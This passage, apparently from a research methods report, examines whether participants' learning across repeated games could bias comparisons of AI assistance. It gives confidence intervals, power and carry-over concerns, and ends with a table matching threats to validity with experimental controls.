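The difference between the first and third games was 0.055, with a standard error of about 0.033, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.12. Scores could have stayed the same or risen by as much as 0.12, which is more than the largest estimated benefit of any form of AI help (0.084). The study had an 80% chance of detecting learning only if it raised scores by at least about 0.09.

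Whether the difference is statistically significant also depends on which games are compared. Testing the third game against the average of the other two would give a p-value of about 0.04 or 0.05. A test chosen after seeing the scores would be poor evidence for learning, but this one shows how close the result is to the threshold for significance. To show that learning was negligible, researchers should decide beforehand how much learning would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that amount.

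Balancing the order in which people receive different forms of help keeps ordinary learning from biasing the comparison, but it may not prevent carry-over from one form to the next. Zhu and colleagues note that people who begin with an AI that trades on their behalf may learn bolder strategies and use them in later games, and that 81 groups are too few to test for this.

### Matching threats to controls

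| Threat | Control |
|---|---|
| Rapid learning in the first few trials | Equal practice for all groups |
| Misunderstood instructions | A check that everyone completes before seeing explanations |
| Late cases are easier or harder than early ones | A different random order for each participant |
| People respond to having an explanation, whatever its content | A placebo group in addition to the AI-only group |
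| People ignore the explanation | A record of reading, without dropping those who didn't read |
| Groups complete different numbers of trials | A trial-number term |
| The explanation changes how fast people learn | A condition-by-trial term |
| AI help always comes second | A randomly assigned group that repeats the first condition |
| A small study finds no significant learning | An interval, compared with the smallest change that would matter |
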